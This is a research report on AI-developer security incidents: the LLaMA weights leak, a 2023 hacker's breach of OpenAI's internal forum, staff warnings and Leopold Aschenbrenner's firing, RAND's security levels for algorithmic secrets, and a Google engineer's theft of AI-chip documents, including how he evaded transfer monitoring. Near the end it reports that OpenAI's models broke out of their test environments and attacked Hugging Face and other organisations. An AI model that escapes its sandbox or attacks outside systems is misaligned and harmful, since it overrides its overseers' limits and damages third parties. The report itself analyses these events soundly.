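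Two-party control, which Anthropic proposed that July, would not have solved the problem. Requiring two Meta employees to approve every application might have kept out some doubtful applicants, but a researcher they both approved could still have posted the file. Encrypted storage, decoy systems and staff monitoring would not have stopped a recipient with a usable copy from sharing it either.

Meta could also have made each download link work only for its intended recipient, which would have stopped Presser's shortcut but not the torrent. Sending the weights only to a few institutions that accepted legal responsibility for them would have reduced the number of possible leakers. The surest way to prevent a leak was to keep the files and let researchers use the model on Meta's computers. Researchers would then have had less freedom to examine the model's inner workings, and that freedom was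 much of the reason for sharing it.

The leak is therefore a poor match for most of the security promises in later safety frameworks, which mainly cover outsiders who break in and insiders who steal. A developer that had never sent its weights to hundreds of strangers could reasonably conclude from the leak that its own arrangements were fine.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior minority-party member of the subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta's protections were so minimal that the company "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated".

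Their most serious allegation was that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks before the release. They also complained that the model would do things ChatGPT refused to do, such as write a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son to ask for money. They accepted that openness can help outsiders find flaws and can stop a few large companies from dominating the field, but pointed out that a developer can't correct or withdraw a model once the public has it.

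The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. Two were about Meta's use of its customers' data. The ones that bear on security included:

- how many researchers Meta had approved, and how it had vetted them
- what safeguards it had used to keep the weights from spreading
- whether it had considered giving access through its own servers instead
- whether it had a policy on when a model should not be public
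- whether it had changed its policies because of the leak, and what it had learned

An honest answer to the last question would settle much of the matter for Meta, but the company does not appear to have published one. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting that week.

The senators' letter did not deter Meta, and several people in the field thought they were wrong to press the company. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told VentureBeat that the letter was a form of intimidation because it implied an "or else" without threatening regulation.

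### Did the leak lead to the White House commitments?

The seven companies made their promise about unreleased weights on 21 July, about six weeks after the letter. The timing suggests that the leak alarmed the senators, the senators put pressure on the government, and the White House then obtained the promise. The evidence that the leak alarmed the senators is excellent, because they gave it as their reason for writing, but the evidence that they put pressure on the government is much weaker.

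The senators' letter can't have started the White House's work on AI or their own subcommittee's, because both were under way before they wrote it. Vice President Harris met the heads of leading AI companies in May, according to GovAI. The subcommittee held a hearing on AI the same month, with Sam Altman of OpenAI among the witnesses, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The leak could still have influenced officials directly, since it came two months before both meetings.

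The promise to release weights only when the company intended to do so looks like a response to a case in which weights spread against the owner's wishes. Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, thought that another leak like LLaMA's would clearly violate it. But Kahn also pointed out that the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best ones then public, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. LLaMA was weaker than those, so an exact repeat of the leak would have fallen outside the promise, which is odd if officials wrote it with that leak in mind.

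The rest of the clause covers insider threats and trade secrets, which fit a different concern from a leak like LLaMA's. GovAI linked the clause to fears of foreign theft and did not mention LLaMA when explaining it. GovAI also reported that White House adviser Anne Neuberger had described government cybersecurity briefings for the companies.

Only timing links the leak to the White House promise. Kahn mentioned the two together but did not claim that one caused the other. No official or executive who took part in the negotiations seems to have publicly confirmed or denied that the leak led to the clause. An account from one of them could settle the question.

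### Llama 2 and Meta's choice to open further

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, three days before the White House announcement. The model was free for anyone to use, including businesses (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). The release suggests that the leak had not convinced Meta it needed tighter control of its weights.

The leak may have pushed Meta towards openness. Fortune (2024) described how LLaMA caught on with developers after it leaked, partly because it was free. The leak was in effect a large, unplanned market test for Meta. By mid-June there were reports that Meta was preparing a version for commercial use, despite the senators' letter.

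Still, the people involved gave other reasons for the open release. In *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*, Goldman (2024) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had argued for it inside the company because language models would become basic infrastructure. Zuckerberg said that existing models were too limited to be very dangerous and that outsiders' feedback would improve them. LeCun had favoured openness for years, so Meta might well have released Llama 2 in the same way if LLaMA had never leaked. The evidence does not prove that the leak made Meta more open or that it made other companies stricter.

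Meta was more careful with Llama 2 in one respect. It told Kahn that its own experts and selected outsiders had tested the model, and that it had trained the model to resist prompts likely to produce criminal or hateful content. The senators had criticised the lack of such work on LLaMA. But Meta now wanted to convince the public that it had a usable product, which was reason enough to test it, and anyone with the weights could undo the training.

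An open release also removes the problem of leaks, because no recipient can leak a model that everyone is meant to have. Meta could keep its July promise without improving its vetting, and it continued to publish Llama weights until April 2025. Zuckerberg acknowledged that a large enough change in abilities might make a model unsafe to release, as Fortune (2025) noted. He based this on what future models might do, and had said much the same in June 2023.

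### How much risk did the leaked weights add?

People disagreed from the first week about how dangerous the leak was, and the answer determines whether developers should have treated it as a warning. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish called the release a terrible idea and told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the leak had produced the worst combination, because most of the public still had no easy access to the model but any malicious person who looked for it could find it.

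Clark worried that, because nobody knew everything these models could do, each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability after it was too late to take the model back. In late February he had bet that the weights would be on a torrent site within six months, and they were there in about a week. He saw Meta as competing by being more open than its rivals, and he expected others to go further. He did not say the release was bad overall, and he thought it would lead to a lot of good science.

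The sceptics asked for evidence of harm. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Verge, said that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count students' cheating or websites full of AI spam as malicious use. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was leading an open project to reproduce LLaMA's training data, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, considered the release an acceptable risk because LLaMA was less capable than the largest private models. He added that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference.

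In December 2023 a Stanford University policy brief supported the sceptics, arguing that the evidence of added risk from open weights in general was limited. If a criminal can already write a convincing phishing email with ChatGPT or by hand, a leaked model adds harm only if it lets the criminal produce more emails or better ones.

The sceptics seem to have been closer to the truth about LLaMA. The senators had every reason to list the worst abuses they could find, but three months after the leak their examples for LLaMA were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers. Their more serious examples involved other models. LLaMA's record is weak evidence about later, more capable models, however, and a developer that waits for documented harm before protecting a model will be acting too late to recall the weights.

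A third group thought the argument was largely over. Willison wrote that the technology was "not going to be un-invented" and that people should work out constructive uses for it. That was true of LLaMA, but developers could still decide who would get models that no one had yet trained.

In its first policy, Anthropic saw little risk of catastrophe from someone merely possessing Claude 2, which was more capable than LLaMA. By that standard, the LLaMA leak was not a disaster. At most, it showed how fast weights spread, which would matter more for the next generation of models.

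### The links to later promises

Only timing links the leak to any stronger security promise from Meta, and Llama 2 makes even that link look doubtful. Meta signed the White House commitments, but so did six companies that had suffered no such leak. It published its safety framework in February 2025, almost two years after the torrent appeared.

For the other developers, too, only the timing suggests a link between the leak and stronger security. The link is most plausible for Anthropic, because Clark, one of its founders, wrote about the leak within three days and the company proposed stricter controls on weights that July. But Clark objected that Meta had handed the weights out, while two-party control protects against theft. OpenAI and Google were already keeping their leading models private when LLaMA leaked, so they had no comparable distribution scheme to tighten. Goldman reported that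 in February 2024 Google released Gemma, open models based on the same research as its private Gemini models.

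## What was taken from OpenAI in 2023, and did the breach or staff warnings change its security?

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of how its technology worked. Nobody has reported that the hacker reached any weights. OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it on 4 July 2024. Before and after the breach, employees warned the company's leaders that its secrets were too easy to steal. OpenAI tightened its security in 2024 and 2025, but it has not publicly attributed the changes to the breach or the warnings, and the most detailed press account of them gives a different cause.

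### What the hacker took

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, relies on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. They said the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest work but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

Executives told the staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government. They therefore saw no threat to national security, so the company did not tell the FBI.

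Whether customers lost data does not affect how valuable the stolen research was. OpenAI's own judgment that the hacker was a private individual is more relevant, but without the FBI the company was less likely to find out if that judgment was wrong. A private hacker can also sell what they find to a government.

SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) called the breach relatively insignificant, assuming it was no worse than executives had told staff. That assumption is hard to check because OpenAI has not explained how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or which projects the discussions covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a stolen password, a software flaw or a careless employee was to blame, or which new rule would have been the natural response.

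At the time, people in the industry did not think such a theft would be a disaster. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that someone else getting hold of her company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm. She said it might help a bad actor later on, but called that very speculative.

### Why rules for weights do not protect a forum

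Most of the promises in the developers' safety frameworks concern weights, but the hacker took algorithmic secrets. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain why the two need different protection. They consulted 20 experts on AI and security and used the results to extend RAND's five-step scale for weights to algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper.

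The second level of RAND's security scale for weights requires a company to keep them only on servers, not on laptops. An idea can't be confined this way, because the same training method may exist in a program, an internal document and several researchers' heads, and a thief needs only one of them. Ideas also lack the protection that weights get from their large size. The experts thought an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

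Stolen weights also give a thief only one finished model, while a thief with chips, data and engineers can apply a stolen method to every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had stolen this technique before its publication could have made all its own models more useful.

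From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. On average, then, a thief who obtained everything a leading developer had learned in a year would need almost two thirds less computing power to match that developer.

The measures that RAND adds for insights look quite unlike a lock on a weight file.

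| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders on the network and on important devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, and never over insecure channels |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people, sensitivity labels on documents, and monitoring of staff for unusual behaviour |
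| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Separate encryption for each compartment, shielded rooms, and limits on foreign travel |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No remote work on the most sensitive research, and nobody with access to two top compartments |

Neither two-party control over weights nor encrypting weights on their way to the chip would have hindered the 2023 hacker, who did not need to open a weight file. Limits on large transfers out of the network do little to stop someone from copying text. The need-to-know sharing at level 2 could have helped, because someone who broke into one employee's account would have seen only that employee's projects.

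RAND considers level 2 cheap, and many leading developers may already meet it. The rules start to slow researchers down at level 3. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures were effective but expensive, and disagreed about whether the extra protection was worth the cost.

If OpenAI learned from the breach, it should have compartmentalized its internal information. Stricter rules for model weights would be much weaker evidence that it had learned.

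### The two dates

OpenAI's leaders knew of the breach by April 2023, so it could have influenced every security promise the company made from the White House commitments of July 2023 onwards, as well as its framework of December 2023 and its six proposals of May 2024. The first public report of the breach came on 4 July 2024, too late to have influenced that framework or those proposals, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's first framework or the promises at the Seoul summit.

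Rival developers may have heard rumours of the breach. Leading researchers at different companies in San Francisco know one another, and a former OpenAI employee alluded to the breach on a podcast a month before the *New York Times* article. But nobody at another developer has said they knew about it.

OpenAI's commitment in its December 2023 framework to protect algorithmic secrets as well as weights fits the breach better than any other early promise. OpenAI published the framework eight months after the staff meeting, so the commitment could have been a response to the breach. But Anthropic had promised in September 2023 to limit knowledge of its training techniques to people who needed it, apparently without knowing what had happened at OpenAI, so a developer could evidently think of this rule without suffering a breach. OpenAI's version also applied only once a model was dangerous enough,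 so it would not necessarily have kept another intruder out of the forum that winter.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to the *New York Times*, he sent the board a memo after the breach, arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

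Aschenbrenner gave a slightly different account in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 podcast interview with Patel. He said he had written the memo and shown it to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful, before the incident occurred. A few weeks after he shared it, what he called a major security incident led him to send it to a couple of board members.

His dates at OpenAI are hard to reconcile with the date of the breach. Fortune (2025) describes his time there as a year, and he left about two months before he published an essay in June 2024, so he would have arrived in roughly April 2023. Executives were already telling staff about the breach by then, so he could hardly have written a memo several weeks before it happened. Perhaps he learned of the breach late, or perhaps he meant another incident that has not been made public. The *New York Times* took his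 remark to refer to the breach. A footnote to the transcript retracts a link to a different event but does not name the right one.

Aschenbrenner had the impression that the board then pressed the company's leaders about security. This is the best evidence that any warning had an effect, but it is secondhand. The leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said someone there told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He admitted that he could have been more diplomatic.

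### Why OpenAI dismissed him

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported the firing in The Information, a technology news site, and cited a source who said that he and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, had allegedly leaked information. They wrote that it was unclear what the two had leaked. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) described it as a leak to journalists.

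Aschenbrenner told Patel that the supposed leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures. He had removed a reference to a planned computing cluster, then sent the document to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do anything the human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was harmless because the company had publicly announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team. He also said sending such ideas to outsiders was normal at OpenAI at the time.

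He said OpenAI told him that the leak alone would have led to a warning, but that it was firing him because he had already received one over the security memo. It also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the *New York Times* that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

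The SecurityWeek article gives the memo as the more likely reason. But both accounts may be true. If OpenAI fired him over the document and counted the earlier warning against him, the company could honestly say that it fired him for leaking, and he could honestly say that he would have kept his job without the memo. OpenAI has not published any record that would settle the question.

The dismissal does little to show whether the memo improved security, since leaders who resent an employee for going over their heads can still act on what the employee wrote. Aschenbrenner did not think OpenAI's leaders had acted on it. He said they would tell him that security was their top priority, then fail to put it first whenever it required serious money or a trade-off.

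### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays about the future of AI. He argued his case on security in one of them, "Lock Down the Labs", which covered all the leading American developers. He expected AGI within a few years and thought that governments would then do almost anything to steal it.

He argued that developers needed to protect algorithmic secrets from foreign governments years before weights needed the same protection. In his view, stealing the weights of GPT-4 would not help China much without the recipe for making the model. Stealing the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself would be a catastrophe, he thought, but no such model existed yet. He believed that researchers were already inventing the methods for building one in 2024.

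He also estimated the value of the secrets. Better methods were making training about half an order of magnitude, or roughly three times, more efficient each year, close to the RAND report's figure. At that rate, two years of progress are worth ten times as much computing power, and four years a hundred times. He guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs by a factor of about three. So the United States was going to great expense to deny China an advantage about as large as the one it was losing each year through leaked secrets.

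Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but he guessed that only dozens needed the full details of any one breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor them. He pointed to trading firms, some of which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. He thought these practices would help against everyday industrial espionage, but he wanted the US government to step in to stop a determined state, with security clearances for researchers and data centres cut off from outside networks.

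Aschenbrenner accepted that a company slowed by 10% because of stricter security could fall behind its rivals. But he argued that if every American developer accepted the same delay, the country would keep most of its lead instead of having all of it stolen.

Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the *New York Times* that the company needed the best people in the world and had to work out how to handle the risks of hiring them. Federal and California law also bars OpenAI from rejecting people for their nationality. Aschenbrenner did not propose doing so, but the US normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so his plan would shut out many of the researchers Knight wanted to keep.

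*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Aschenbrenner's framing of AI as a matter of national security, arguing that it helps create the dangerous rivalry he claimed only to describe. This is a serious objection to his politics, but a company can have weak security whether or not he was right about China.

Aschenbrenner's evidence of weak security was mostly general observations, such as that researchers gossiped at parties and that anyone could look through office windows. He also predicted that American developers would leak the key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. This is still hard to check, because a rival that stole a method looks much like one that invented it independently, and neither has a reason to disclose how it got the method. Aschenbrenner had a grievance against OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and according to Fortune, he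 later based a hedge fund's investments on the essay. Still, others who worked at OpenAI have since described similar weaknesses.

### Other employees' warnings

Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and listed security among the neglected subjects. He gave no details of any security problem and did not mention the breach.

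More specific complaints became public in November 2026. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, cites five people who said that employees had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The employees had gone to top executives and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

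The complaints were about algorithmic secrets. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The employees worried that an intruder could find crucial information there, much as the 2023 hacker had in OpenAI's messaging systems.

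OpenAI replied that the shared store did not contain the weights and that its most sensitive work was in separate stores with strict access rules. The company and one of the five sources said OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive research. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments.

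The five anonymous sources spoke to Reuters after US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. After something goes wrong, people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. But the five agreed on details as specific as where the company kept its documents, which makes their accounts better evidence than Aschenbrenner's remarks about parties.

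Knight had told the *New York Times* in 2024, "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT". This is compatible with the employees' story, since a company can spend money on security for years and still let too many people read too much. But if the employees are right about when they started warning OpenAI's leaders, the leaders had been told about the weakness before the breach.

### What changed in 2024

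OpenAI made two visible changes in the weeks before the *New York Times* disclosed the breach on 4 July 2024, so the disclosure did not cause them. At the end of May it set up a Safety and Security Committee to consider how it should handle the risks of future technology. In June it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, to its board and to the committee.

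The breach is not a very convincing explanation for the new committee or Nakasone's appointment, because it happened more than a year earlier. The warnings were more recent. OpenAI announced the committee less than two weeks after Leike resigned, and Nakasone's experience is much more relevant to the foreign spies Aschenbrenner feared than to a hacker whom the company believed to be acting alone. But Leike's departure had brought OpenAI criticism over safety in general, which was reason enough for a new committee. A company that wanted good relations with the US government would also have found a retired general useful. Nobody involved seems to have said that an employee's warning led to either decision.

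A less visible change is better evidence that the breach affected OpenAI's security. While developing o1, which it released in September 2024, OpenAI let employees discuss the project only with colleagues who had clearance for it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes this practice as "tenting", and it also restricted access to code and data. Of OpenAI's changes, this one most closely matches the breach, because a hacker who got into the account of an employee without clearance should have found much less about o1.

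However, OpenAI had other reasons to keep o1 secret. The model used a new approach to reasoning, and the company had many competitors. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that Anthropic, which had disclosed no similar breach, was also locking down its technical operations, so OpenAI might well have done the same even if it hadn't been hacked.

### The tightening reported in 2025

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing several people close to OpenAI, that the company had overhauled its security. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reproduces the opening of the report. The sources said OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and had sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training that model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation.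 One person close to the security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous".

The changes went well beyond distillation:

- Tenting spread to more projects, and OpenAI vetted its staff more thoroughly.
- Employees had to scan their fingerprints to enter some laboratories.
- Internal systems stayed off the internet unless someone explicitly approved a connection. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes this as a way to stop weights from leaking.
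- OpenAI physically separated part of its infrastructure from outside networks.
- It hired more security staff. Dane Stuckey, formerly of the software company Palantir, had become its chief information security officer.

One person told the *Financial Times* that under the new rules employees at first had access to either everything or nothing, and that the barriers between teams slowed their work. OpenAI later let more people see the particular things they needed. The RAND report expects this trade-off between security and speed from its third security level upwards, and the slowdown suggests that the restrictions were real.

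The rules do little against distillation, though, because a fingerprint scanner in San Francisco does not stop anyone from asking a model questions. The company added separate defences against distillation. DeepSeek's release probably prompted the other measures by showing how close a Chinese rival had come, which made every secret seem more worth protecting. US officials had also warned technology start-ups in 2024 that foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data.

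OpenAI denied that any one event led to the changes and presented them as part of a broader investment in security. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the company insisted they were not a response to a specific breach. Taken literally, this rules out the 2023 breach as a cause, but the denial is weak evidence because a company has reasons not to blame its own breach. It is more telling that the *Financial Times*' sources, who were willing to describe a cause that embarrassed OpenAI, named DeepSeek and not the breach in the published accounts of what they said.

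### Did the weakness go away?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that OpenAI had still not fully solved the problem. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of another *New York Times* investigation, reports that independent researchers found flaws that let them view employees' internal communications, the same kind of material the hacker read in 2023. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded them when they contacted it. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to the summary printed with The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

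Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, explains how outside researchers, apparently the team from Hacktron, got into OpenAI's internal systems in under three days. They combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services. The breach shows that earlier reforms had left a way in, but the defences could still have improved since 2023, because the researchers had help from an AI model that did not exist then.

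Employees were also still warning the company. The same *New York Times* investigation found that two of them had emailed executives to say they thought OpenAI was not monitoring or securing its tests of new models well enough. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

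After that attack, OpenAI suspended some of its training and announced new security protocols, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Also in August, an OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November OpenAI announced that outside researchers would join a new "security sprint", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The company has published nothing comparable about the 2023 breach.

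### Grades for the breach and the warnings

The breach came before all of OpenAI's stronger security promises, and the promise to protect algorithmic secrets fits what the hacker took, but neither OpenAI nor any outside account connects the breach to the promises. The breach also preceded OpenAI's tenting in 2024, but the timing is again the only evidence of a link. This link is more plausible because tenting limits what an intruder can read, though tenting was an internal practice and not a published promise. The breach could have influenced other developers only from July 2024, and their later frameworks do not mention it. The only reported link is between DeepSeek's release and OpenAI's faster tightening of security in 2025.

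The employees' warnings are also linked to security changes only by timing, and the testimony is evidence against a causal link. Aschenbrenner believed that his memo led the board to question OpenAI's leaders, but he did not describe any resulting change in security. He said that other priorities kept taking precedence over security, and Reuters' sources said two years later that some other employees had reached much the same conclusion.

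## What did a Google engineer steal, and did security promises change afterwards?

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, secretly copied documents about the company's AI supercomputers for about a year from May 2022. During that time he became technology chief of one Chinese company and prepared to found another. The documents covered chips, networking and data-centre software, not model weights. A US jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework ten weeks after prosecutors unsealed the case, and it added protection against insiders in April 2026, but only the timing links either step to Ding.

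### How Ding copied the documents

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The job let him read confidential information about the machines, the software and the models that ran on them, so he didn't have to break in, unlike the hacker who read OpenAI's internal messages.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes his method in detail. On 21 May 2022 he began copying the contents of internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. He did this from time to time until 2 May 2023.

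Google monitored and logged certain transfers of data out of its network. Prosecutors alleged that pasting the material into Apple Notes and converting the notes to PDFs helped Ding avoid immediate detection. They did not explain why, but monitoring systems often identify a protected file by its name, label or exact contents, and a PDF made from pasted notes may match none of these.

Prosecutors first alleged that the engineer stole more than 500 files, then more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). By June 2026 their count was 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages. Only 105 of the documents were in dispute as trade secrets at the trial.

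### The Chinese companies

Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer. The pay was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October 2022 and helped Rongshu raise money from investors, without ever telling Google.

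By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded a company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. It planned to build a cluster management system, the software that divides work among thousands of chips. Google's version was close to what he worked on at Google. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups, and gave one of its affiliates 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital.

On 24 November 2023 he pitched the company to investors in Beijing. Five days later he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

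Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail. Grant Fondo, a lawyer for Ding, replied that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

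### How Google found out

Google first noticed a problem in December 2023. On December 2, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he wanted them as a record of his own work and didn't intend to leave the company. He signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything confidential. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or his companies.

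Google left his network access in place for another three weeks. During that time he downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December.

Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security cameras had also recorded someone else scanning Ding's badge at his office on three days when he was in China. Prosecutors said this was his former intern. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

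Google had therefore logged the uploads and had most of the evidence it needed, but it took 19 months from the first upload to discover what he was doing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft. Google did detect the December upload, but it found the much larger set only after it learned about a pitch to investors.

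### What was in the documents

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three covered tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs: the chip's inner workings, the machines and systems built from it, and the software that distributes work among them. Two covered the equipment and software that Google developed around graphics processing units (GPUs), chips it buys from another company. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card with a Google-designed component that moves data quickly between machines.

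Ding took plans for the computing systems that developers use to train and run models. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia. None of the categories of stolen material included model weights. They did not include recipes for training a model either, so the theft also differed from the loss of research discussions at OpenAI.

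The two sides disagreed about how much the documents were worth. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. The defence compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on building the machines. A start-up would have needed a great deal of money to use the plans, but they would still have been valuable to one that could raise it, because they would have spared it years of failed designs.

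The two sides also disagreed about how secret the documents were, which matters more for security. Prosecutors alleged that Google restricted access to employees whose work related to the subject. The defence said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that Google had already published some of the information in patents. Fondo told the jury that nobody seemed to understand Google's labelling system.

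The jury sided with the prosecution. But the law only requires the owner of a trade secret to take reasonable measures to protect it, which is a much lower standard than good security against insiders. Both descriptions of access may also be accurate for different documents. If the defence was even roughly right about the 160,000, far too many people at Google could read sensitive material, a weakness similar to the one OpenAI's employees complained about.

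### Two offences with different kinds of intent

Prosecutors unsealed the first indictment on 6 March 2024, charging Ding with theft of trade secrets. A superseding indictment on 4 February 2025 added economic espionage. It charged him with both offences for each of the seven categories of trade secrets, making 14 counts.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
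|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind, including strategic or reputational |
| What the thief must know or intend | To benefit someone else economically, and that the theft will injure the owner | That the theft will benefit the foreign government or its instrumentality or agent |
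| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Result for Ding's seven counts | Convictions stand, but he is appealing | The judge acquitted him after the jury had convicted him |

An instrumentality is a body that a government controls, which can include a company or university. A private start-up is not an instrumentality merely because it is in China, so stealing designs for such a company may be a serious crime but not economic espionage.

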